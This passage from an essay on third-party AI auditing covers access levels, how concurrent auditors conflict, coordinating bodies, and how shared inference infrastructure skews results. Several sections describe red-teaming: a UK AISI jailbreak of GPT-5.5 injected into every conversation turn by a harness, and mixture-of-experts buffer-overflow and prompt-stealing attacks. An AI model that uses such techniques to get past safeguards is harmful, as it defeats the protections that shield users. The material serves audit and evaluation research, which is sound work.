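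That October, Stanford, MIT, Princeton and the nonprofit Humane Intelligence held a workshop where speakers discussed the idea. Many agreed that outside evaluators needed more protection, according to Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024). They were thinking of software security, where researchers already had reporting channels, legal protections and paid rewards for finding bugs. According to Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 2)* (2024), Deb Raji, who has worked as an auditor, listed the lack of protection against retaliation among the obstacles auditors face.

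Safe harbours are the closest option here to open entry, since the developer doesn't pick who benefits. But they offer little, because an uninvited researcher gets no unreleased model, no reduced-safeguard variant and no extra quota. Protection from suspension is also hard to apply, because a researcher's jailbreak attempt looks much like a criminal's and the developer needs some way to tell them apart. The obvious way is to register researchers, but then somebody has to decide who may register.

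Under the embedded-assessment proposal, the developer would promise by contract not to take legal action against embedded evaluators for good-faith work within the agreed scope. Without that protection, fear of a lawsuit could lead an auditor to test less or soften its report. But the promise covers only evaluators the developer has already let in.

### When two auditors hold the same right

If auditors A, B and C each get AL1 access for 20 business days and take turns, the last one finishes after 60 business days, or twelve weeks. Few developers would wait that long, so the access periods will overlap.

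Suppose the service can handle 1,000 outside requests an hour. A needs 200, B 900 and C 150, which adds up to 1,250. One fair-looking rule cuts everybody by a fifth, leaving A with 160, B with 720 and C with 120. Another serves A and C in full and gives B the remaining 650. The first rule slows A's long tasks and may cause some to time out, while under the second B loses more than a quarter of its attacks. AL1 allows both rules because it specifies 20 days but not how many requests an auditor can make in them.

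More hardware would solve that problem, but it wouldn't settle which version everyone tests. Charnock and colleagues value stable access to one version because it lets others repeat the results. They also warn that a model may change so much over 20 business days that the auditors' version no longer resembles the release. In the invented case, A wants the old snapshot until its tasks are done, and B wants the new one to see whether the fix for its jailbreak works. The developer can serve both versions if it has the capacity and staff. If it can't, it has to deny either A's right to a stable model or B's right to a relevant one.

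Embedded auditors could interfere with each other even without using any quota. Attacks on a live monitoring system can set off false alarms, and the embedded-assessment proposal suggests tagging evaluators' traffic so that staff can filter the alerts. Suppose one organisation runs these attacks while a second measures how often alarms are false. The second needs to see the tags so that it can exclude the first's attacks from its sample. But if the staff who respond to alarms can also see the tags, the first organisation can't learn how they would respond to a real attack. Nobody has reported this happening, but it follows fairly directly from putting two auditors in the same live system.

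The taxonomy has no rule for resolving any of these conflicts between auditors. To address limited capacity, it proposes clearer standards, which save negotiating time, and a dedicated liaison at the developer. The embedded-assessment proposal adds contract templates. These measures reduce the work of hosting each auditor, so a developer can host more of them, but a liaison with two urgent requests and one free engineer still needs a rule for which request comes first.

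A rule requiring developers to give specific reasons for refusing access would help somewhat. A developer could still turn auditor B away because another auditor was using the machines, but it would have to tell B so, and B could report it. This would create a record of blocking that now looks like ordinary delay, and over several releases the records would show whether the same auditors kept being turned away.

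The terms could also reserve a minimum number of requests for each auditor, require notice before a version changes, and add a day for every day lost to another auditor's incident. That would probably be enough for three auditors. These guarantees are harder to keep under open entry, because each new auditor who qualifies adds another reserved minimum. Once the minimums exceed what the service can supply, the developer would, as things stand, have to turn a qualified auditor away.

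## The case for a common coordinating body

When a model service can't serve every qualified auditor at once, somebody has to decide who waits. Supporters of a common body want it to make that decision, because the developer has a stake in what the auditors find and each auditor would put its own tests first. An outside coordinator could also read every auditor's test plan and notice where two of them overlap or clash. Auditors have good reason not to show those plans to the developer, which could use them to prepare the model.

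The common body could take any of four forms:

- Public institutes test a model jointly and divide the work among themselves.
- One organisation tests the model once, and everyone who needs the results receives them.
- A supervisor accredits private auditors and checks their work.
- A regulator has its own legal right to examine the model.

Only joint testing by public institutes has much of a track record.

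### Joint tests by the US and UK institutes

In late 2024, UK AISI and the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI, now CAISI) tested two models together before release. For an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each institute ran its own tests, and the two worked together on methods and on interpreting the results (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). Both published findings on hacking, software development and safeguards. US AISI also published its biology findings, but UK AISI withheld its own.

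US AISI and UK AISI used the same basic agent loop and followed the same steps. They did trial runs on a small set of tasks, repaired prompts and environments, and then ran everything. But they chose different tasks. US AISI relied on public benchmarks, while UK AISI had written some of its hacking tasks privately.

The two institutes got different answers about whether o1, the OpenAI model they tested next, was better at hacking than existing models. The figures below, from their joint report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024), give the share of tasks that a model solved at least once in ten attempts.

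| | US AISI | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Cybench, 40 challenges from public hacking competitions | 47 challenges, 32 of them private |
| o1 | 45% | 79% at "technical non-expert" level, 36% at "apprentice" level |
| Best comparison model | 35% | 90% and 46% |

From the American result alone, a reader would conclude that o1 was ahead, but from the British one that it was level or slightly behind. The results don't contradict each other, since the tasks differed and neither gap is large. The American gap is four tasks out of 40. UK AISI considered o1 to be within the margin of error of the best comparison models, and the report's own summary gives o1 46% at apprentice level, which would be a tie. Readers learned more from two institutes than from one, mainly because the institutes hadn't agreed on a single test.

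A second institute adds little protection against a poor snapshot if both institutes test the same one. Two institutes received an early version of o1 that had trouble calling tools and formatting its output, and both had to adapt their agents to cope.

Both institutes continued to work with the same developers under separate agreements. Before deployment, each examined several versions of the filters that Anthropic uses against jailbreaks on models such as Claude Opus 4.

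This side-by-side arrangement faltered in September 2026. UK AISI got no pre-release access to Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic offered only to US organisations. Later that month, the White House reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep their newest models from UK AISI until US authorities had tested them (ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, citing Politico). A US official said the White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before American partners received the models (Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*). In October, the UK's AI minister said UK AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon (The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*).

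If the reports are right, this was blocking, because one auditor's claim to go first delayed another's access. It was also a loose form of coordination, in which nationality decided who went first.

### The International Network's exercises

Both institutes belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), which has ten members, including the EU, Japan and Kenya. The UK coordinates the network, according to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*. That role concerns measurement methods and gives the UK no say over who gets access to a model.

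In a 2024 pilot, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes tested whether three institutes could get the same score from the same model (*Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*). The US, UK and Singapore institutes gave Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, a well-known set of school mathematics problems. Their scores differed by more than 5 percentage points. They then shared code and output logs, and traced the difference to how their software extracted answers and how much text it allowed the model to write. After the fix, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, close to the US score of 96.4% and the UK score of 94.8%.

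The gap was wider on a reading test, where the US team measured a score of 82.7 out of 100, Singapore's 77.5 and the UK's 73.3. The US team had spent longer on its prompts and had the model reason before answering, while the others gave basic instructions, so this time the gap didn't come from a mistake. Which score is right depends on whether the auditor wants to know what the model does for a casual user or what a determined user can get out of it.

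Singapore, Japan and the UK led the next exercise, which tested whether models follow safety rules in different languages (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, 2025). The third exercise tested agents, and it is the most useful here because members divided the work in two ways. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes both.

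Singapore ran the main data leakage and fraud tests in English and eight other languages. Members with native speakers then graded the transcripts of the agents' actions. France and South Korea ran some variations of their own, but the exercise mostly involved many people studying a single set of runs. This arrangement would suit a shared endpoint well, since reading transcripts uses none of the quota.

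UK AISI, the EU AI Office and Australia ran the same baseline hacking tests on two open-source models, with ten attempts at each task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens. Each then changed different settings. They found that uncertainty in the success rate fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off, and that extra tokens made almost no difference beyond a million. Findings like these could help a coordinator judge how much capacity a test needs. These numbers may not apply to newer models, though, because the two models solved only about a tenth of the harder tasks, and a stronger model might make good use of more tokens.

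A badly built harness could also use up much of a shared quota. When the testers removed the tool for running Python code but still mentioned it in the instructions, token use on the easier tasks rose 13-fold for one model and 120-fold for the other.

The models in the pilot and the hacking exercise had open weights, so each institute could use its own copy without waiting for a developer's permission. This work therefore did not test the hard part of sharing, where several auditors depend on one developer for access to the same model.

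### One test, shared results

Pooling could go further if one organisation ran the test and the others only received the results. In February 2025, the data and testing company Scale AI announced an agreement of this kind with US AISI. The two would develop tests together, Scale would run them, and a developer could test its model once and choose whether to share the results with a global network of government institutes. Scale argued that each government would otherwise have to build its own costly testing facilities.

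If ten institutes wanted the same test, running it once for all of them would put a tenth of the load on a shared endpoint. But they would have to rely on one company's competence and honesty, and the developer could withhold a bad result. The choice of tester also matters because a tester may have ties to a developer. In June 2025, Meta, which develops frontier models itself, bought 49% of Scale, though without voting rights.

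The partnership's first benchmark, DualChem, appeared well over a year after the announcement. It has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm, and Scale ran it on about 30 models, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. (CAISI had by then become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.) The best models answered roughly 67% correctly. The benchmark is useful, and Scale kept the questions private so that models couldn't learn them. But a company running its own benchmark on many models falls short of a developer testing once and sharing the result with several governments, and there is no public sign that the latter has happened.

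### A supervisor of private auditors

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that private organisations do the testing and a public-interest body oversee them. Its four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) indicate how much confidence an audit can justify. Charnock and colleagues proposed separate Access Levels, which describe what an auditor may use.

| Level | Duration | Access | Who audits | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
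| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions, with raw reasoning and a switch for the safety filters | One organisation or a small team | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Grey-box access, internal safety documents, staff interviews | Accredited organisations under a lead auditor | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, and authority to examine any decision | Several accredited auditors, whose work an oversight body can inspect | Several million dollars a year |
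| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Also hardware checks, tamper-evident logs and unannounced inspections | Several independently selected teams, probably with government involvement | Several million dollars a year |

An AAL-1 auditor largely trusts the company's statements and can find glaring problems but not deliberate concealment. An AAL-2 audit should catch sloppy practice and cherry-picked results. AAL-3 should expose most concealment, and AAL-4 is meant to be reliable even if the company tries to deceive its auditors. The proposal recommends AAL-1 for frontier AI generally and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. As of January 2026, it considered AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible, and its cost estimates are very uncertain.

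Under the proposal, an accreditation programme would certify auditors in tiers, with endorsements for specialities. An "auditor of auditors" would set standards, subject to final government approval, and could revoke an auditor's accreditation. The model for this is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Accounting firms must register with the PCAOB before auditing companies listed in the US. It inspects their work and can fine or bar them.

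This would answer the question of who counts as qualified, which is one of those that open entry raises. A company would also find it harder to hire a pliant auditor if the supervisor could read the audit files and withdraw the auditor's licence. But the PCAOB supervises audit quality and doesn't schedule audits. One firm usually signs a listed company's accounts, so the board has never needed a rule for when several firms want access to the same ledger at the same time.

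The proposal comes closest to such a rule with its lead auditor, who coordinates the specialists on an audit and takes responsibility for the result. If A, B and C were subcontractors on one audit, the lead auditor could tell B to run its heavy traffic after A had finished. But most auditors now work under separate agreements, and if A, B and C did too, nobody would have that authority. At AAL-4 the proposal calls for several teams with no shared dependencies, and a common scheduler would be a shared dependency. An independent team could accept a timetable from outside, but it shouldn't have to take its methods or its snapshot from whoever sets the timetable.

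### Legal rights of access

In the EU, the Commission can demand access itself. Article 92 of the AI Act lets its AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model if the developer's documents aren't enough to establish whether the developer complies with the Act. The office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks (large-scale risks from the most capable models), particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. The Commission can appoint independent experts and request access through the ordinary programming interface or by other technical means, including source code. It must give its reasons and a deadline. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

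Article 92 also has the Commission adopt implementing rules, such as the draft mentioned earlier, on how evaluations work and how it selects experts.

No other auditor described so far has comparable power. But Article 92 gives the Commission a right against the developer and no role in managing other auditors. If the Commission's deadline falls in the week when UK AISI and Apollo are testing, the article has no rule for who goes first. The developer would probably serve the Commission first because it can impose fines. The Commission's right would then make the other auditors' access less certain, unless it agreed its dates with them or used the results they already had.

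State legislation in the US does even less about such conflicts. Illinois's SB 315 provides for a single hired auditor, so it has little need for rules on disputes between auditors. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the state's attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI developers, and certified developers would have had some protection in lawsuits. Several such organisations could have existed at once, but the developer would have chosen among them. AB 1405, another California bill from that year, would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and let people report their misconduct. Neither California bill, as introduced, had a rule for dividing an access window between auditors.

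### What telescope allocation could teach

Astronomers have long had to share scarce instruments. Requests for time on the Hubble Space Telescope, for example, regularly total several times what is available. Panels of astronomers rank the proposals without knowing who wrote them, the director of the institute that runs Hubble's science programme makes the final selection, and planners then schedule the chosen observations. The director can keep back up to a tenth of the time for urgent or unexpected requests. Astronomers must justify repeating an existing observation, and those whose observation fails can apply for another.

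Much of this would carry over to auditing. The most useful feature is probably the separation of ranking from scheduling. An outside panel could decide which tests matter most, and the developer's engineers could set the timetable, since they know when a new checkpoint is due. A reserve would help auditors who discover halfway through that they need more access, and the rule on repeats would allow deliberate replication but prevent accidental duplication.

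At the hourly rates given earlier, the service in the invented case can handle 240,000 outside requests over ten days and nights. A, B and C want 48,000, 216,000 and 36,000, or 300,000 in total. A coordinator that held back a tenth of capacity in reserve would have 216,000 to allocate. If A and C got everything they asked for, B would get 132,000, about 61% of its request. If A planned ten attempts at each task and the coordinator had evidence that five would do nearly as well, halving A's attempts would free 24,000 requests and give B 72% of its request.

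Other features of Hubble's system fit less well. Hubble's main selection is yearly, but auditors may get two weeks' notice of a model, so a panel would have to rank standing test plans before it knew which model was coming. Anonymous ranking would need a separate security check, because it matters a great deal who receives a variant with its safeguards off. Auditing can also lead to changes in the model, since a developer may patch it as soon as B reports a successful attack, whereas observing a galaxy doesn't change it.

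The biggest difference is ownership. Hubble's managers run the telescope whose time they allocate, whereas a coordinator of AI audits would allocate time on a system that belongs to the company being audited, so it would need either a binding promise from the company or a law. UK AISI is an obvious candidate for the job but isn't asking for such authority. It said in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it does not want to mandate requirements for developers. Britain's renewed agreement with Canada goes only as far as "exploring" coordinated evaluation activities, according to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *UK-Canada Renewed AI Security Partnership*.

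### Bottlenecks, capture and uniform methods

If every auditor has to go through one office, a staff shortage there delays them all. CAISSI, for example, has about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to an Associated Press report in El Comercio, *Crece la preocupación por la seguridad de la IA en EE. UU*. It hired a director in April 2026 and dismissed him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The centre has also stopped publishing its research. An office in that condition would struggle to schedule a dozen auditors within the two weeks before a release, and developers would have a plausible excuse for going ahead without it.

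A common body also gives anyone who wants to influence the auditors a single place to apply pressure. Two former officials told the Associated Press that a White House office had recently asked CAISSI staff to report to it informally. Some critics fear that officials could alter or bury findings to please the industry, while others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and attention. There is no public evidence that anyone has changed a finding. But CAISI (2026) had already announced in February that it would "advocate for U.S. interests" in the international discussions, and the request to put US testing first followed in September. A government that pressures one of several independent auditors still has to deal with the others, but a government that controls the coordinator can decide whether the others get access at all.

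The usual remedy is to divide the coordinator's power. Governments could jointly appoint the panel that ranks the tests, a levy on all developers could fund it, and auditors could have a right to written reasons and a quick appeal. Each of these safeguards takes time, so the more of them a coordinator has, the slower it is likely to be.

Whether auditors should use common methods is harder to judge, because comparability is one of the main reasons to coordinate. The Network now has a common practice for automated tests, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), and guidance of this kind would probably have saved the three institutes in the pilot some debugging. But the institutes found the fault in Singapore's result only because the other two had written their own software. If all three had used Singapore's code, they would have agreed on a score about 6 points too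 low and had no reason to look further. Uniform methods make auditors' errors more alike, so each additional auditor can add less.

The third exercise suggests a reasonable compromise. Every institute first ran the same baseline, which showed whether their set-ups matched. Each then varied something different. A coordinator could require a small common test from all auditors and leave the rest of the access window to their own methods. The baseline would use some of the quota, but it would let auditors quickly check whether they were all testing the same model.

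## Does one auditor's traffic change another's results?

Two auditors can run the same test on the same snapshot and get different scores because of other traffic on the servers. Auditor B's traffic changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers for auditor A, may change which parts of the network process A's text, and can slow A's tasks. B's findings may also lead the developer to change the safeguards during A's tests. Researchers have measured some of these effects quite carefully, though mostly in settings without several auditors.

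### How a shared endpoint handles requests

A language model writes one token at a time, and for each token the processor has to read the model's weights from memory. This takes much of the time, so writing the next token for many requests at once takes little longer than for one. Serving software therefore processes requests in batches. If the batch is full, a new request waits in a queue until another answer finishes and frees a place. The other requests in the batch with A's can change many times while the model writes A's answer.

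The software also caches the values the model computed for text it has already read. Agents depend heavily on this cache because A's harness resends the whole history of a task at every step, and without the cache the model would have to process all of it again. Many servers reuse cached values when two requests begin with the same text, which saves time but can leak information between users. The cache takes up memory, so if B sends thousands of prompts, the software may discard A's cached history to make room, and A's next step will take longer.

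Auditors probably account for a tiny share of a model's traffic once it is public. Before release, their share could be much larger, although other people may be using the model too. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) mentions nearly 200 early-access partners who tried that model before its launch.

### Different answers at temperature zero

Auditors who want repeatable results often set the model's temperature to zero. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each token, and at zero it always chooses the most probable one. Even then, the same prompt doesn't always produce the same answer on most services. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traced most of this variation to changes in server load.

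Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, and the same happens with the other 4, so the total is 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. A language model does a vast number of such additions for every token.

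The order of addition depends on the batch size. With a large batch, the software can give each processor core a whole request to work on. With a small batch, that would leave some cores idle, so the software splits a single request's sum among several cores and adds up the parts. The same batch always gives the same result, but A has no control over how many other requests are in the batch. B affects A's answer only by changing the batch size, and no information passes from B's prompt to A's answer.

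Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, asked the open model Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, with answers of 1,000 tokens each. It got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". The two continuations must have been almost equally probable at that point, so a tiny rounding difference was enough to change the choice, which then affected the rest of the answer.

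Both birthplaces are correct, so it would be a mistake to read too much into the 80 answers. The experiment measured differences in wording, not in test scores. Rounding doesn't obviously favour right answers over wrong ones, so it probably makes scores noisier without raising or lowering them on average. It can still affect individual findings. If B reports that a prompt got past the safeguards and the developer can't reproduce the result, the prompt may have worked only in batches of a certain size.

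In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus measured how much scores vary between runs. They collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, using three models and two harnesses. A score from one run per problem could differ by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they picked, and its standard deviation was above 1.5 points even at temperature zero. If A's and C's scores each had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between them would have a standard deviation of about 2.1 points (1.5 × √2), so a gap of 3 or 4 points would be unremarkable. These figures include every source of randomness in the runs, so they don't show how much came from other users. Still, such interference would have to be fairly large for an auditor to notice it in a single score.

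Thinking Machines Lab also built a fix that makes the software add each request's numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. The lab had to change three operations: matrix multiplication, a normalisation step, and attention (the step in which the model combines information from earlier tokens). In attention, for example, ordinary software might split 1,000 earlier tokens into four groups of 250 to keep four cores busy, and into a different number of groups under a different load. The fixed version always splits them into three groups of 256 and one of 232. With these changes, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

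The fix slows the model down. In a test with a much smaller model on one processor, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 seconds with the first version of the fix and 42 seconds with an improved one. If the improved version slowed the invented service in the same proportion, its capacity would drop from 1,000 requests an hour to about 620, and A, B and C already want more than it can supply. The code was not well optimised, and interest in the problem has continued. *State of the Model Serving Communities* (Rozenbaum, Lee and colleagues, 2026) listed it among the topics that developers of vLLM, a popular serving program, had recently covered. For now, a developer that removed this source of noise for auditors might have to allow them fewer requests.

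### Competition for experts

Requests can affect each other more directly in a mixture-of-experts model. Such a model contains many small subnetworks, called experts, and a router sends each token to the few that score highest for it. Some systems limit how many tokens an expert can take from one batch, so that no expert becomes overloaded. With such a limit, which experts process a token can depend on the other tokens in the batch.

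Suppose an expert has room for two tokens and four are routed to it, two from B and two from C. In the simplest scheme, the router fills the places in order, so if B's tokens come first, C's go to another expert or miss the step. *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts* (2024) uses this for an attack in which an adversary fills certain experts to change how the model processes someone else's input. The last request in a batch is the most exposed. When the targeted input always came first, the attack failed to cause an error, but even then other requests could affect its routing if each token went to more than one expert.

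*Scaling Vision with Sparse Mixture of Experts* (2021) ranks tokens by the router's scores instead of their position, but tokens from every image in a batch still compete for the same places. In another method, each expert chooses its own tokens. According to *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts* (2024), every expert then takes the same number, K = γT/N, where T is the number of tokens in the batch, N the number of experts and γ the average number of experts per token. With 8,000 tokens, 64 experts and γ = 2, each expert takes 250. One of C's tokens that ranks 240th for an expert gets a place, but if B's prompts replace some of the ordinary traffic and 100 of their tokens rank higher, C's token drops to 340th and loses its place.

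In this case, the content of B's prompts matters as well as their number. B's attacks would displace more of C's tokens if the attacks were also about biology and used the same experts. Unlike rounding, this displacement could push C's results in one direction, because C would lose the experts it needed most whenever B sent a lot of traffic.

Whether this happens to real auditors depends on how developers serve their models, which outsiders usually can't tell. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists dropping tokens over capacity as a common method in production. *Selective Sinkhorn Routing for Improved Sparse Mixture of Experts* (2025) argues that the load should be balanced only during training, and that a model in use should route each input purely on its content. It argues that balancing a single input perfectly would mean sending it equally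 to all the experts, which defeats the purpose of having them.

The Feynman experiment is slightly reassuring because Qwen3-235B is a mixture-of-experts model, and its answers no longer differed once Thinking Machines Lab had fixed the rounding. Competition for experts therefore had no visible effect in that set-up. But all 1,000 requests used the same prompt, whereas three auditors would run different tests.

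### Slow service and failed tasks

The most important way one auditor's traffic can affect another's score is probably by slowing the model down. Suppose one of auditor A's tasks needs 120,000 tokens and has a 60-minute limit. At 50 tokens a second, the model finishes in 40 minutes. If another auditor's traffic slows it to 30 tokens a second, it would need about 67 minutes, so A records a failure even though the model would have written the same solution.

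The slowdown would affect A's test set unevenly. In 60 minutes the model can write 180,000 tokens at the higher speed and 108,000 at the lower one. Short tasks pass at either speed, but every task that needs between 108,000 and 180,000 tokens fails at the lower one. Those long tasks matter most if A is trying to find the longest piece of work that the model can do alone. A slow service can make a model look less capable than it is but never more capable, and underestimating is the worse error in a test of dangerous abilities.

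Interference is especially likely to hide rare successes. UK AISI gave GPT-5.5 a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take an expert about 20 hours. According to OpenAI, the model completed it in one attempt out of ten, and GPT-5.4 had never managed it. If a model's true success rate is 10%, ten attempts have a 65% chance of producing at least one success. If slow service ruins three of them, the chance drops to 52%, and the auditor could easily publish a finding that the model can't complete the attack when it can.

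Counting tokens instead of minutes avoids most of this. UK AISI limited GPT-5.5 to 100 million tokens per attempt on these simulated networks, so slower service alone would not have used up the limit. But the access window still ends on a fixed date, and an auditor with slow service uses fewer tokens by then. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reported that raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens in an earlier UK AISI evaluation improved performance by up to 59%. An auditor with time to use only 10 million tokens would have missed that improvement.

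### Infrastructure noise in coding tests

An agent's sandbox also affects its score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports an experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that an agent solves by typing commands. Anthropic had noticed that its scores didn't match the public leaderboard and up to 6% of tasks were failing because of faults in the computing environment. Each task comes with recommended amounts of processor power and memory, and Anthropic's system stopped any sandbox that exceeded them even for a moment.

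Anthropic then ran the test under six resource settings, from strict enforcement of the recommended amounts to no limit, keeping the Claude model, harness and tasks the same.

| Resources | Failures caused by the environment | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended amount, strictly enforced | 5.8% | Baseline |
| Up to three times the recommended amount | 2.1% | No clear change (p = 0.40) |
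| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

Up to three times the recommended amount, the extra resources mostly kept runs going that would have failed anyway. Beyond that, they let the model solve problems in ways that weren't possible with less. On one statistics task, some models first installed a large set of standard software, which ran out of memory under tight limits but worked under generous ones. Other models wrote the mathematics from scratch and needed very little memory. Tight and generous limits therefore tested somewhat different abilities.

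The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need fewer resources. Anthropic ran 227 problems ten times each, and the score was 1.54 points higher with five times the memory. It recommended treating leaderboard gaps of less than 3 points with scepticism unless the testers have documented and matched their set-ups.

These results apply to auditors only if they share the sandboxes. If A and B rent their own computers, B can't use up A's memory. If the developer or a common body runs the sandboxes for both, B can, and the gap between results with strict and unlimited resources roughly indicates how large the effect might be. Anthropic also noticed that success rates varied with the time of day. It thought the likely cause was slower responses from the model service during heavy traffic, which would be interference between users, but it did not measure the effect. A developer can protect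 its own tests by reserving hardware for them, but Anthropic acknowledged that outside evaluators can't easily do the same.

Infrastructure trouble can also remove tasks from a test. OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems on its models o3 and o4-mini for this reason, according to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*. It ran 34 of the 40 problems in a hacking test on GPT-5.5 for the same reason. Two testers can therefore publish scores on the same benchmark after leaving out different problems.

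### When the system changes between two tests

A developer that fixes a fault during the access window changes what the other auditors are testing. The clearest documented example of this problem is the GPT-5.5 jailbreak from April 2026. The jailbreak got harmful answers to every malicious hacking request that OpenAI had given UK AISI, including in long tasks with tools. UK AISI used Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, to build a harness that inserted the jailbreak into each turn of the conversation and kept it working. OpenAI then changed its safeguards several times.

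UK AISI's retest failed because the version it received had what OpenAI called a configuration issue. OpenAI did not publicly explain the issue. Its system card says that the launch configuration blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak from its other outside testers' campaigns, but not whether those campaigns included UK AISI's attack. The best evidence of whether the launch configuration blocked that attack would have been UK AISI running its own harness again on the released version.

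Transformer, which criticised the release, accepted that the updated safeguards might be sound and that OpenAI had other protections, such as banning suspicious accounts. Nothing suggests that another auditor's work caused the faulty retest. But the retest shows that a small problem can invalidate a result when safeguards are changing quickly, even when the auditor is capable and the developer wants the test to go ahead.

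Several versions of GPT-5.5 were in use at once. CAISI and UK AISI each had a checkpoint representative of the launch model and another that refused fewer hacking requests. For part of its work, CAISI started with the first and switched to the second when the model refused, so the result describes a combination that no customer could use. Apollo compared its checkpoint with an earlier one and with pre-release checkpoints of previous models. OpenAI's comparisons used the latest versions of its older models, whose scores may have changed since launch. These choices were reasonable for the separate tests, but a reader who compared the results would be comparing different systems.

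In the invented case, if A's tasks involve hacking, the filter the developer adds on day four to stop B's attack may also block some of A's commands and lower A's success rate. A might wrongly conclude that the later tasks were harder. C could see more refusals on its biology questions and wrongly conclude that the model was cautious. More repetitions after day four wouldn't reveal either mistake.

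### Testing whether two endpoints serve the same model

Auditors can check for some of these changes themselves by comparing two endpoints' answers to the same prompts. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a test for customers who suspect that a provider has altered a model. A provider might save money, for example, by quantizing the model, which means storing its weights with fewer digits.

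The test measures how similar the answers are within each set and between the two sets. In simplified form, for sets X and Y:

MMD² = average similarity within X + average similarity within Y − 2 × average similarity between X and Y

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares two sets of answers, X and Y, one from each endpoint, using a measure of how similar any two answers are. One simple measure counts the positions at which two answers have the same character. If both sets come from the same model, an answer in X should be about as similar to those in Y as to the others in X, and the MMD will be close to zero. To decide how large a value is suspicious, the tester pools the answers, splits them at random into two new sets and recalculates the MMD, repeating this many times. If the real value is larger than 95% of the random ones, the tester concludes that the endpoints differ.

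Gao and colleagues' test had a median power (the chance of detecting a real difference) of 77.4% across a range of alterations, using an average of ten answers per prompt. In summer 2024 they then tested 31 commercial endpoints that each supposedly served one of four Llama models. Eleven gave answers that didn't match the weights Meta had released, so a model's name is evidently weak evidence of what an endpoint serves.

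*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a cheaper approach for a tester who has a full copy of the original model. The tester buys one answer per prompt from the endpoint, generates many from the copy, and ranks the bought answer among them by a numerical score. If the models are the same, every rank should be equally likely. The test can also reveal an added instruction or further training, and it is designed to handle a dishonest provider that substitutes another model only some of the time.

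These tests have serious limits. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) applied Gao and colleagues' method to quantized versions of smaller models and reports that the method's power stayed below 20% and was usually close to 5%, which is no better than a random alarm. The method also failed when only a fifth of the answers came from a substitute model. Different serving software could also make the same model look like two different ones. A positive result is therefore a reason to ask the developer what changed, but auditors can't take a negative result as proof that the model stayed the same.

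Outside auditors rarely have a copy of an unreleased model, but they don't need one to compare endpoints with each other. A and C could each send the same 20 short prompts ten times from their own accounts and test whether the answers match. That would take 400 requests, or less than half an hour of the invented service's capacity. A could also compare the answers it received on day one and day six. If it ran a daily test with a 5% false-alarm rate, it would have a 40% chance of at least one false alarm in ten days, so it should set a stricter threshold.

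The prompts have to suit the suspected change. Questions about history may not reveal a new filter on hacking, since the model behind the filter is still the same. A useful set would include a few requests close to the limit of what the safeguards allow.

### Several researchers inside one loaded model

Sharing a model becomes harder when auditors have white-box access. An auditor who studies the model's mechanisms may want to alter its activations during a computation to see how the answer changes. If the alteration stayed in the shared model, it would affect every other user.

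The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a US research service for models with open weights, has an engineering solution to this problem. It keeps one copy of a model loaded and lets many researchers experiment on it (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024, *NNsight and NDIF*). A researcher writes the experiment on their own computer with a tool called NNsight, which turns it into an intervention graph, a list of operations and the points where they connect to the model's own calculation. Each connection either reads a value from the model or puts a changed value back.

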